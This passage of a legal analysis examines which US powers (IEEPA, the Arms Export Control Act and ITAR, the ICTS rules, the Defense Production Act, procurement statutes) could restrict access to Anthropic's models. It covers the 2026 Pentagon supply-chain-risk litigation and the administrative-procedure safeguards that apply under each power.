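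Banning a transaction with a foreigner is a much more ordinary use of IEEPA. The majority wrote that each verb in section 1702 covers something a President might do in "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and gave prohibiting transactions as an example. Anthropic is a domestic company engaged in foreign commerce, so this passage helps the government. But the justices didn't try to define the outer limits of the power over imports, and the case wasn't about AI.

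Anthropic could find more support in the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive branch claims an extraordinary power of great economic or political importance. Roberts applied the doctrine to the tariffs and refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. Three more reached the same result by reading the statute in the usual way, and the three dissenters thought IEEPA authorized tariffs.

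There is therefore no majority for applying the doctrine to IEEPA. An order covering two models would also have a far smaller economic effect than the tariffs, which the government expected to cut the deficit by $4 trillion. A licensing system for every advanced American model would be easier to challenge, because opponents could argue that Congress would have said so if it had meant to let the President control a whole industry's foreign sales.

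Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing alone, relied on committee reports to argue that Congress meant IEEPA as a power "to freeze and control foreign property transactions". That description fits a Russian oligarch's bank account better than an American company's own product, though it fits a foreigner's subscription to the product better than the product itself.

The majority's close reading of the text could help either side, because the word "prohibit" favors the President and the phrase "any information" favors Anthropic. The decision also makes it risky for the President to let Anthropic keep its foreign customers in return for a share of the revenue, since the company could argue that the payment was a tax.

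### An order for one company's model

The table lists the main parts of an order that would bar foreigners from using Anthropic's two models, with the arguments on each side.

| Part of the order | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency over foreign hackers and spies who use American AI | The threat comes from abroad, and the 2015 cyber emergency is a precedent | A weak safeguard in San Francisco is a domestic problem |
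| A ban on giving foreigners the weights | A transfer to a foreigner involves a foreign interest | Weights may count as information |
| A ban on running the models for foreigners | IEEPA covers services, so remote use needn't be an export | Most of the answers sent abroad are probably exempt |
| A ban on access for Anthropic's foreign staff | Employment is a transaction with a foreign national | The link between a British engineer and the emergency is weak |
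| Power for Commerce or Treasury to license exceptions | The President can delegate IEEPA powers to agencies | Licenses can't bring exempt information back under control |

The President could direct the order at one company, since section 1702 allows action through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise". But OFAC has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter, according to Harvard Law Review. If no existing emergency covered the threat, the President would have to declare one first, so a cabinet secretary couldn't start the process alone the way Lutnick did.

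Drafters could try to protect the order by adding that it doesn't apply to anything the statute exempts. Anthropic would then have to work out which conversations were exempt, and mistakes could bring civil fines of up to $250,000 (before adjustments for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The statute also shields companies from liability for what they do in good faith to comply. A cautious company would therefore have good reason to cut off too many customers rather than too few, as Anthropic did in June.

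A narrower order would be easier to defend. The President could ban model-weight transfers to, and hands-on technical work for, named hacking groups, foreign military laboratories and the companies that buy for them. Such a ban would resemble ordinary sanctions, and its link to the emergency would be clear. It would also address a criticism Judge Nichols made in the TikTok case. *Another Court Loss for President's TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future* reports that he found Commerce had probably acted unlawfully by failing to consider workable alternatives to a ban.

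LawAI suggests another approach, which is to require American labs to put their models through safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. This would address the safeguard more directly than a nationality rule does, but it would still restrict foreign access until a model passed, so the exemption for information would apply to it too.

These orders would do little to cut off access to a model whose developer had already posted the weights online. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, points out that open-source software escapes restrictions on foreign investment because people can use it without entering into a transaction. IEEPA has a similar weakness, because there may be no contract or payment for the President to block when a foreigner downloads the weights for free.

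For a closed model like Fable 5, the President could start by requiring better records. Section 1702 lets the President make companies keep full records of transactions involving foreign interests and hand them over. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule under IEEPA that would have made cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who might be training dangerous AI models. A similar rule for chatbots would burden users, who could argue that it indirectly regulates information. But it wouldn't cut anyone off, and it would give Anthropic a way to tell a hospital in Toronto from a military buyer using a false address.

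## Could a model be controlled as a weapon under the Arms Export Control Act?

The State Department could probably add a model like Fable 5 to its list of weapons, and that would solve some of the legal problems with Commerce's approach. The AECA covers services as well as goods, so State wouldn't have to show that a conversation sends software or technology to anyone. The AECA also lacks IEEPA's exemption for information. But no entry on the list clearly covered Fable 5 in June 2026, and State would have had to treat a general-purpose consumer product as a weapon.

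### How an item becomes a defense article

Section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act lets the President control exports and imports of "defense articles and defense services" and decide which items count as either (govinfo, *Control of arms exports and imports*). Congress set only a broad purpose for these controls, "world peace and the security and foreign policy of the United States". The President doesn't have to declare an emergency or name a hostile buyer.

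The Secretary of State exercises these powers for the President. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the ITAR, which include the U.S. Munitions List.

eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* gives State several ways to control an item. The item may match an existing entry, or it may have "the equivalent performance capabilities" of something on the list. State can also add an item that provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage such that it warrants control".

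An item's intended use, by itself, isn't a factor, so Anthropic couldn't defeat a listing just by showing that most people use Fable 5 for office work. LawAI describes the ITAR as covering items with strictly military applications, which fairly summarizes most of the list but isn't the legal test.

The State Department would have a better case for controlling Mythos 5 than Fable 5. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5 from the public is decent evidence that it provides a critical advantage. It's hard to argue that Fable 5 does too if Anthropic is right that other public models could match what the June bypass allowed. But the two products share the same underlying model, so a control on the weights would cover both.

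### Entries that might already fit

The Munitions List, as published by eCFR, has several entries that a model with strong hacking or weapons-design abilities might match.

| Entry | What it covers | Problem for a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| XI(a)(4), electronic warfare | Systems that hinder the "operation, or effectiveness of adversary electronics" | The examples are jamming and similar equipment |
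| XI(b), intelligence electronics | Software specially designed for intelligence purposes that exploits or analyzes electronic signals | Anthropic designed the model for general use |
| XIII(b)(3), codebreaking | "Military or intelligence cryptanalytic" software | The model is a civilian product, even if it can help break codes |
| XIII(i), stealth | Software for designing platforms that are hard to detect | The model can help a designer but isn't ordinary design software |
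| XVI(b), nuclear weapons | Tools that simulate nuclear explosions or their effects | The model might write such a tool without being one |
| XVII, classified items | Unlisted articles that are classified for national security | Fable 5 was on public sale |
| XXI, catch-all | Any unlisted article that State decides to include | State has to find a critical advantage |

The electronic warfare entry is the easiest to read as covering hacking, because a program that disables an enemy's computers hinders the enemy's electronics, but that reading would also turn a lot of ordinary security-testing software into weapons. The intelligence entry fits Fable 5 much less well than it would fit a version of Claude that Anthropic had built for a spy agency to analyze intercepted messages.

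That leaves Category XXI, which covers articles that no other entry describes. The director of State's Office of Defense Trade Controls Policy can put an item there until the department amends the proper category. The eCFR's *General Policies and Processes* requires State to consider what the item does, how well it does it, and how other countries control such items. Anthropic would have a stronger case if allied governments left similar models uncontrolled, but State could still list the model.

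### Answers as technical data

The State Department can also control a model's output. The definition in eCFR's *Technical data* covers information "required for" work such as designing, producing, operating or repairing a defense article. A model's answer can meet that definition even if the model itself isn't on the US Munitions List.

A detailed guidance design for a listed missile would probably qualify. An explanation of how rockets work wouldn't, because the definition, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, excludes general principles commonly taught in schools and universities. It also excludes information in the public domain.

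According to Just Security, the ITAR define "public domain" narrowly, by particular channels such as bookstores and public libraries, while the EAR exclude anything on an unrestricted public website. A chatbot could therefore repeat something from the web that is outside Commerce's rules (the EAR) but still covered by State's (the ITAR). The same article says that neither department has issued authoritative guidance on AI outputs.

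The controls on technical data are a poor basis for an order about hacking, however. Instructions for breaking into a hospital's network aren't information for building or using a weapon, because the hospital's software isn't a defense article. They might qualify if the target were a listed military system. The controls suit a model that helps people design missiles much better than one that finds flaws in civilian software, as the public complaint about Fable 5 said it did.

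### Running a model as a defense service

Under eCFR's *Defense service*, in the version in force in June 2026, a company provides a defense service when it assists foreign persons, whether in the United States or abroad, with activities that include the "operation" or "use" of defense articles. Performing such a service for a foreign person is itself an export under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*.

If State had listed Fable 5, Anthropic would arguably have been helping foreign customers use a defense article every time it ran the model for them. The developer in Vancouver and the French student in Boston would then both have been receiving a defense service. State wouldn't have needed to argue that the model had crossed a border or that a prompt reveals how the model works. BIS's 2014 opinion on cloud software wouldn't have helped Anthropic, because it interprets only the EAR.

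The control on defense services fits remote access much better than anything in the EAR does, but its reach depends on what "assistance" means. The usual examples involve people with expertise. In a 2026 rule, the State Department treated helping a foreign person maintain, repair or operate certain listed military aircraft as a defense service. Anthropic could argue that it sells access to a tool and doesn't help customers operate one of their own.

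The State Department has the stronger argument. A company that flew a listed drone on surveillance missions for a foreign army could hardly claim that keeping the drone meant it had provided no defense service. Still, the department would be applying the definition to millions of automated conversations, most of which have nothing to do with war.

The service rules could also apply even if the model itself isn't listed. If a user in another country asks Fable 5 to help redesign part of a listed missile, the missile is the defense article and the help may be a defense service. A company needs State's approval for such a service even if it relies only on public-domain information, according to the rules' text on Lexaris. The exclusion that keeps public information from counting as technical data therefore wouldn't necessarily protect Anthropic here. But this theory covers only users working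 on weapons, so it would be a very weak basis for cutting off everyone else.

The State Department (2024) proposed a rule that would more closely address the danger officials described in June. It would cover paid help with intelligence activities for a foreign government, unit or force, or for anyone acting on its behalf, even when no weapon is involved. Under the rule, Anthropic would need approval before helping a foreign spy agency hack a civilian network.

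The proposal exempted information technology services that support ordinary business activities and aren't specific to one industry. The State Department said these could include cloud infrastructure and software that companies use over the internet. Under this exception, a foreign ministry could presumably have kept using a chatbot for payroll, but not to plan an intrusion.

State also proposed adding "disabling" and "degradation" to the definition to make clear that it covers cyberattacks on weapons. The department said the existing definition already covered such work. None of the new wording was in force on June 12, 2026, so State would have needed to list the model before it could stop Anthropic from serving ordinary foreign customers.

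### When encryption was a munition

The government has treated mass-market software as a weapon before. Until 1996, the Munitions List covered most software that could keep messages secret, including programs for businesses and home computers. A company that wasn't sure whether the list covered its product could ask the State Department for a "commodity jurisdiction" decision, which State made in consultation with the Commerce and Defense Departments. EPIC's old copy of the *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* describes this procedure, which still exists.

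These decisions could be odd. In 1994, State told the engineer Phil Karn that a book of encryption source code could leave the country freely, but a floppy disk containing code from the book was a defense article. Software companies adapted by making two versions of their products. Netscape, for example, offered Americans a browser with strong encryption and most foreigners a weaker one. Programmers challenged the controls on free-speech grounds, and American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors.

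President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list in November 1996, through Executive Order 13026. Encryption designed for military use stayed with the State Department and is still on the Munitions List. Clinton's order justified the controls on software by what it could do rather than the information it contained. That reasoning would also fit an AI model, since officials were worried about Fable 5's abilities, not about what someone might learn from reading its weights.

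Commerce then let companies export somewhat stronger encryption for up to two years if they committed to building "key recovery" into future products, which would let the authorities read encrypted messages. Lutnick's withdrawal of the June controls was a similar bargain. In January 2000, Commerce dropped most of the remaining limits on retail encryption and generally required only a one-time technical review.

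The State Department could cite this history to show that civilian software can be a munition. But the government stopped treating commercial encryption as one, and the obvious approach for AI is to divide control the way it did for encryption. The Commerce Department would control the public version of Claude, and the State Department would control a version built for a military or intelligence agency.

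A munitions control on Fable 5 would be much easier for the State Department to enforce than the old one on encryption. Anyone who had a copy of an encryption program could send it abroad, but Fable 5's users never get a copy of the model. The department could lose this advantage if someone stole the weights.

### What a listing would mean for Anthropic

Anthropic would have to register with the State Department even if it stopped serving foreigners, because the ITAR require American manufacturers of defense articles to register whether or not they export. It would also need approval to give the weights to nearly any foreign person, or to run the model for one if that counts as a defense service.

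The same rules would apply to other companies that handled the weights, including any cloud provider that stored them. A defense article stays under the State Department's control even after someone builds it into another product. If a carmaker put a listed model into a dashboard computer, exporting each car could require a munitions license.

The ITAR contain exemptions, including some for close allies such as Britain, Canada and Australia, but a company using one must record the end user's name and address, the stated use, the date and the person responsible for the transaction for each export. To send technical data electronically under an exemption, it must also complete a written certification and keep it for five years. These requirements are manageable for a shipment of radar parts, but Anthropic might have to meet them for every foreign customer, and perhaps for individual conversations,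 depending on what the State Department counted as an export.

The State Department has a policy of denying licenses for certain countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, and most license exemptions don't apply to them. It revised the policy's provisions in September 2026, according to CM Trade Law. Anthropic already barred use from China, so if its model had been listed, the denial policy would have changed less than the requirement to get licenses for customers in friendly countries.

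For a customer like the Canadian hospital, a listing would have been milder than Lutnick's letter in one way. State's policy of denial is limited to particular countries and parties, whereas the presumption of denial under section 744.22 applies wherever the customer is. But State can refuse an application, or suspend an approval without notice, whenever it considers that "advisable", so a hospital that built its billing system on the product would risk losing access overnight.

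As in June, Americans could lose access too, even though they wouldn't need a license.

### How quickly State could act

The State Department usually takes months to change the Munitions List. In one recent update, it published an interim rule in January and a final rule in August that took effect in September (State Department, 2025).

Section 126.2 of the ITAR gives the State Department a faster method, by letting a deputy assistant secretary temporarily change any of the regulations in the interest of security and foreign policy. State used this power in July 2015 to add software to the entry on intelligence electronics. The change was due to expire that December, but State has kept extending it, most recently until August 2028, in its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026). State didn't have to take public comments, because the law exempts military and foreign affairs functions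 from that requirement.

That precedent shows that State can act quickly and that a temporary control can last thirteen years. It is a weaker guide to what State can add to the list, because the department said it was only clarifying a control on software that had always been there, whereas Fable 5 would have been a new kind of defense article.

The State Department could have published a short notice that put Fable 5 and its weights in Category XXI and explained that running the model for a foreign person was a defense service. Officials would have needed to find that the model provided a critical advantage and to describe the article. If the Defense and Commerce departments had agreed, officials could plausibly have finished in days.

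The commodity jurisdiction procedure would have been slower. The applicant starts it by submitting a form, and State gives a preliminary response within ten working days. If there is no final decision after 45 days, the applicant can ask State to speed up. But under the note on Category XXI, the director doesn't have to wait for a company to ask.

Undoing a listing could take longer than making one. Under section 38(f) of the AECA, the President must notify congressional committees 30 days before removing an item from the Munitions List. Anthropic restored Fable 5 after 18 days, which would have been too soon for a formal removal. The State Department might have allowed access sooner by licensing the customers or by adding their use of the model to section 120.54 of its regulations, which lists activities that don't count as exports.

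### Why officials may have preferred Commerce

Lutnick relied only on Commerce's powers, and we can only infer why State was left out. One reason was probably Commerce's experience. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had spent years writing rules for AI chips, and the bureau's AI Diffusion Rule, which covered model weights, was still on the books in June. Commerce formally rescinded it only in November, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). State would have been entering an area that Commerce already regulated.

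A letter also let officials single out Anthropic. If State had listed Fable 5, the equivalent-performance test would have raised the question of whether OpenAI and other competitors were making munitions too. That would have been awkward for the administration, because the President had disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models ten days earlier.

Officials would have had good reason to choose State if they had cared most about winning in court. State's rules on services suit remote access better than the EAR do, and Congress has barred courts from reviewing a decision to designate an item as a defense article. Their choice of Commerce suggests they wanted a control they could impose on one company overnight and withdraw just as easily.

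## Can the ICTS rules or any other power close an American model to American users?

Neither the ICTS rules nor any other power can probably close an American model to ordinary American customers. Americans lost access to Fable 5 in June only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners, and an order under IEEPA or the AECA would have cut them off in the same indirect way.

Commerce can use the ICTS rules to stop Americans from buying or using a product in the United States, but only if the product comes from someone with ties to a foreign adversary, and Anthropic is an American company. A few other laws apply directly to American companies. The Pentagon used two of them against Anthropic in March 2026, three months before Lutnick's letter, but those laws cover only what the government buys, not what the public may use.

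### How the ICTS rules work

President Trump signed Executive Order 13873 in May 2019, when officials feared that Chinese equipment makers such as Huawei could spy on American phone networks or shut them down. In the order, he declared an emergency under IEEPA and gave the Commerce Department power to block risky technology. Commerce's rules are in part 791 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and an office within BIS administers them.

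To prohibit a transaction, or to set conditions on it, Commerce has to establish three things:

- **The transaction.** Someone under US jurisdiction is acquiring, importing, installing, dealing in or using information technology or a related service, and a foreign country or foreign national has some interest in it.
- **The supplier.** The people who designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the technology are owned by a foreign adversary, controlled by one, or subject to its jurisdiction or direction.
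- **The risk.** The transaction creates an undue risk of sabotage to American networks or of catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure, or some other unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety.

A chatbot would easily count as information technology, and the rules specifically cover technology that is integral to artificial intelligence. The harder requirement to meet is that the supplier have ties to a foreign adversary. Commerce's list of foreign adversaries includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. A private company headquartered in one of those countries meets the requirement even if the government there owns none of it, because officials there can give it orders.

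The ICTS rules are meant to keep foreign technology out of the United States, whereas export controls keep American technology from leaving. The ICTS rules can therefore apply to an American user in a way that export controls can't. Because the first condition includes the word "use", Commerce could in principle forbid someone in Chicago from running a Russian program on a home computer.

### The Kaspersky ban

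Commerce issued its first ban on a company's products under these rules in June 2024, against Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company. Antivirus programs are unusually sensitive because they can read almost every file on a computer and constantly download new instructions.

Commerce found that the Russian government could direct Kaspersky's operations and use the company to collect Americans' data, install malicious software or withhold updates. Officials didn't have to show that any of this had happened. Kaspersky denied being a threat and offered to let outsiders check its products, but Commerce concluded that nothing short of a ban would remove the risk.

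Under the ban, Kaspersky had to stop making new sales to Americans on July 20, 2024. It could keep sending updates to existing customers until September 29, which gave them about 100 days from the ban's announcement to find another product. From that date, other companies had to stop reselling Kaspersky's software or building it into their own products. Commerce urged customers to switch but said they wouldn't face penalties for continuing to use what they had. Kaspersky closed its American business that summer.

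Officials cited foreign intelligence services as the reason in both the Kaspersky and Fable 5 cases. The danger was the seller in the Kaspersky case but some of the buyers in the Fable 5 case, and the ICTS rules have no test for dangerous buyers.

The procedures also differed, since Commerce investigated Kaspersky and considered its response before imposing the ban.

### A Chinese model offered in the United States

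The ICTS rules would apply well to a chatbot that a company in Hangzhou runs on its own servers and offers to Americans. The supplier is subject to Chinese jurisdiction, the service comes into the United States, and the subscription gives a foreign company an interest in the transaction. Commerce could cite the risk that Chinese officials would read what Americans type or make the company alter the chatbot's answers. If the company ignored a ban, Commerce could direct the ban at American app stores and hosting companies, as it tried with TikTok.

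The main legal obstacle is IEEPA's exemption for information, which covers both imports and exports and also limits the ICTS rules. After judges relied on the exemption to block the TikTok bans in 2020, Congress passed a separate law in 2024 to force a sale of the app. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

Commerce avoided much of this problem with Kaspersky by banning software that acts on a customer's computer and leaving out purely informational training and threat reports. An AI coding agent that can open files and run commands resembles antivirus software, so Commerce would have a good case for banning a Chinese one. It would have a weaker case against a chatbot that only answers questions, which is closer to TikTok.

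In a third, harder case, the Chinese company posts its model's weights online, and an American company downloads them and runs the model in Ohio. None of the users' data goes to China. Commerce could still argue that a foreign adversary's company developed the technology, and that the Chinese company keeps an interest in it through the copyright it licenses. Commerce could also cite the part of the Kaspersky ban that covered other companies' products. But the sabotage argument is weaker when the developer can't send updates or switch the model off. Commerce would have to show that something harmful is hidden in the weights, and even then no order could recall the copies people already had.

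### An American model used abroad or at home

The ICTS rules wouldn't apply to Claude running in California for a hospital in Toronto, because the supplier is American and the service is leaving the country. They still wouldn't apply if the hospital were a front for Russian military intelligence, because the adversary would be the customer, not the supplier.

Harvard Law Review rejects the executive order as "an ill-fitting basis" because Trump designed it for imports and it depends on identifying foreign adversaries. The article also mentions the opposing argument that Trump declared the emergency because foreign adversaries exploit weaknesses in American information technology, and officials feared that Fable 5 would help people find such weaknesses.

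The ICTS rules don't seem to let the government close an American model to American users. A President could cite the emergency behind those rules in a new order under IEEPA that restricted foreigners' access to American models. But because IEEPA requires a foreign interest, that order wouldn't cover an American in Chicago either.

The ICTS rules don't reach the Chicago user either, unless Commerce can link Anthropic to a foreign adversary. It might try to do so through the company's staff. Under the rules, Chinese citizens count as subject to a foreign adversary wherever they live, unless they are also American citizens or permanent residents. Commerce could argue that Chinese engineers on work visas helped develop Fable 5. But the same reasoning would cover most large American software products, and BIS rejected it in a January 2025 rule on Chinese and Russian technology in cars. Under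 that rule, employing such people isn't enough by itself to bring a product within the ban.

Commerce could also object to a component, such as a Chinese-made part in a data center. The natural remedy would be to ban the part, and Anthropic could replace it and keep the model running.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) dates from the Korean War and lets the President direct American industry for national defense, which Congress has defined very broadly. The government can apply it to a purely domestic company without finding any foreign link.

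Title I of the act lets the government require a company to fill certain orders ahead of its other customers' orders, and lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities". LawAI describes how officials might stretch these powers into a licensing system for AI. They could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met safety requirements, or order companies that didn't to work on something less dangerous than frontier models.

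The government might apply this power to Fable 5 by placing an order large enough to fill the servers that ran it, leaving no capacity for the public. It would presumably have to pay for all that computing and have a defense use for it. An order meant only to keep the servers busy would look like a disguised ban, and Anthropic could argue that Congress gave the President the power to obtain things, not to suppress them.

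LawAI calls such a use "unprecedentedly aggressive" and thinks it unlikely. The government hasn't used the power to allocate since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it used priority orders to get more masks and ventilators made, which is the act's traditional purpose.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) would be more useful for getting information about an AI model than for shutting it down. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their safety tests and how they protected their models' weights. Critics objected that the DPA is about production, not restriction, an argument LawAI considers legally dubious. The objection is stronger against a shutdown, which restricts far more than a reporting duty does. The act also lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defense, with the President's approval and some protection from antitrust suits. LawAI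 suggests that AI labs could use this provision to agree on a pause, but the government couldn't force them to.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA for the opposite purpose, warning Anthropic that he might declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without its usual restrictions. Congress last gave the act a long-term renewal in 2019, which ran until September 2025, so any future order would also depend on later extensions.

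### Section 606(c) and consumer protection

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 sometimes comes up in discussions of an internet "kill switch". It lets the President close radio stations or take control of them after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or another national emergency. The power applies regardless of nationality, so an order against a station could affect every American who relied on it.

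The section also lets the President close devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, but only those suitable for use as a navigational aid over more than five miles, because Congress was worried about enemy aircraft homing in on American signals. All computers emit electromagnetic radiation, but servers running Claude aren't suitable for that use, so this power doesn't let the President close a data center.

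The next paragraph of the act, 606(d), covers wire communications and fits the internet better. It requires a state or threat of war involving the United States, which is much more demanding than an ordinary emergency. Even then, the President would be closing a communications facility, which could cut off many other services along with Claude. Anthropic could also move to another data center unless the order covered that one too. LawAI puts section 606(c) among its less promising options.

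It presents the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, as a more promising option. The commission's authority covers American companies selling to Americans, though it isn't a national-security power. It also fits officials' public complaint that Anthropic was selling a product with a faulty safeguard. The commission would need evidence that the company had misled customers or caused them serious harm, so a flaw that only helped foreign spies would make a weak case.

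### What the Pentagon did in March

The remaining two powers come from procurement law. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier that is a "supply chain risk" from sensitive military computer systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets agencies exclude risky products from their own supply chains. Section 3252 was at issue in the Pentagon dispute, though some accounts of the June shutdown mistakenly say Anthropic fought Lutnick's letter under it.

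The Pentagon dispute began in fall 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Hegseth gave it three days to agree.

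Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. The formal designations under both statutes followed on March 3. The next morning, Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote to its chief executive that "we are very close here".

Michael justified the designation by saying that Anthropic wanted "an operational veto" over the military. He later said the company had proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its two restrictions. He also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The company responded with evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government didn't rebut that evidence.

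The designations directly cut off some Americans. MeriTalk reported that Pentagon staff were losing Claude and that contractors couldn't use it on defense contracts. Other Americans could still use it, and on February 28, the day after Hegseth's announcement, it became the most popular free app on Apple's US App Store, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Hegseth had tried to go much further in his February 27 post, which declared that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even work unrelated to defense. The cloud companies that rent servers to Anthropic also sell to the Pentagon. If they had obeyed, Anthropic might have lost the servers that run Claude, and Americans would then have lost access to the model even though no foreign party was involved. This was the closest the government came in 2026 to closing an American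 model to Americans by direct order. Its lawyers conceded in court that no statute authorized the ban.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. A company excluded under section 4713 has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed its section 3252 challenge in a trial court in San Francisco.

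Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation in March. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit in April, as Industry Trade Associations (2026) noted in a brief supporting Anthropic. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and permanently blocked both the designation and Hegseth's wider ban.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon can choose its own AI supplier. But section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin read it as covering "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond.

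Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, disagreed. He argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier it depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic counts as an adversary.

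The government won the other case, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the designation under section 4713. That statute is worded more loosely. The risk can come from any person and includes the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use.

The majority gave "manipulate" and "deny" their dictionary meanings and required no bad motive, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in the case. To manipulate is to skillfully operate or control something, and to deny is to decline to allow it. On that reading, a company poses a supply-chain risk if it restricts what the Pentagon can do with its model, because the risk comes from "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic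 does it".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception, and pointed out that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce terms the Pentagon finds unreasonable would certainly be a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the law's history shows Congress had different threats in mind. Henderson's reading is more convincing, because the words around "manipulate" in the statute include "sabotage" and "maliciously", and it would be odd to group an openly negotiated license term with those.

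| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Designation upheld, September 25, 2026 |

The two rulings interpret different statutes, so both interpretations can stand. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, because Lin found unlawful retaliation while Katsas concluded that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems under section 4713, whatever happens to the other designation.

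On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. If Katsas's opinion stands, an AI company could lose its Pentagon business for enforcing its own terms of use, but ordinary Americans could still subscribe to its chatbot.

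## Which procedural safeguards apply under each power?

Very few safeguards apply to an is-informed letter. BIS doesn't have to warn the company, ask for public comments, consult other departments or set an end date. The State Department faces about as few procedural limits under the AECA. IEEPA requires the President to report to Congress but doesn't give the company a hearing. Only the ICTS rules require officials to show a company the case against it and consider its response before banning its product, and those rules apply to suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries, not to Anthropic.

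### The ordinary rule and its exceptions

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), an agency normally makes a rule through notice and comment. It must cite its legal authority, explain the rule's basis and purpose, and wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). If someone sues, a court normally checks the decision against the record the agency had when it decided, so officials have good reason to document their evidence.

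Even if these requirements had applied in June, they might not have given Anthropic a comment period. A decision about one company may count as an "order" rather than a "rule", and the APA requires a formal hearing for an order only when another statute does. A court would still have expected Commerce to explain its decision.

The APA also has exceptions. An agency can skip the comment period for "good cause" if it finds that taking comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, but it has to publish its reasons. The exception for "a military or foreign affairs function" is much broader. It removes the comment period, the explanation and the 30-day wait, and the agency doesn't have to show that the matter is urgent.

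Courts disagree about how far the foreign affairs exception goes. *The Lost History of the APA's Foreign Affairs Exception* explains that some ask whether a comment period would have "definitely undesirable international consequences", while others ask whether the subject clearly and directly involves foreign affairs. The government does not automatically win under either test. In 2022, for example, the U.S. Court of International Trade refused to apply the exception to tariffs on Chinese goods, even though they were part of a trade dispute with Beijing.

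In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined that all federal efforts to control "the transfer of goods, services, data, technology, and other items" across the border are a foreign affairs function, according to NAFSA, an association of international educators. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, in *“Foreign Affairs” Assertion May Impact Public Comment, Timing for U.S. Trade Rules* (2025), thought the determination could greatly change how agencies write trade rules. An article in Lawfare described it as an effort to overturn a "settled understanding" that ordinary APA review applies to many trade decisions.

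The critics have the better argument, because courts decide what the APA means and a cabinet secretary can't change its meaning by issuing a notice. Rubio's wording also doesn't cover everyone Lutnick wanted to cut off, such as a French student in Boston using a model on a server in Oregon, because nothing crosses a border in that case.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, proposed decades ago that Congress limit the exception to matters that an executive order specifically requires officials to keep secret. It also urged agencies to take comments voluntarily where they could. Congress never narrowed the exception and instead broadened it for export controls.

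### What ECRA leaves in place

Section 4821(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from the APA's sections on rulemaking, hearings and court review. This exemption is broader than the foreign affairs exception, which does not affect court review. Commerce also doesn't have to show that an order concerns foreign affairs, because the exemption applies to everything it does under ECRA's export control provisions.

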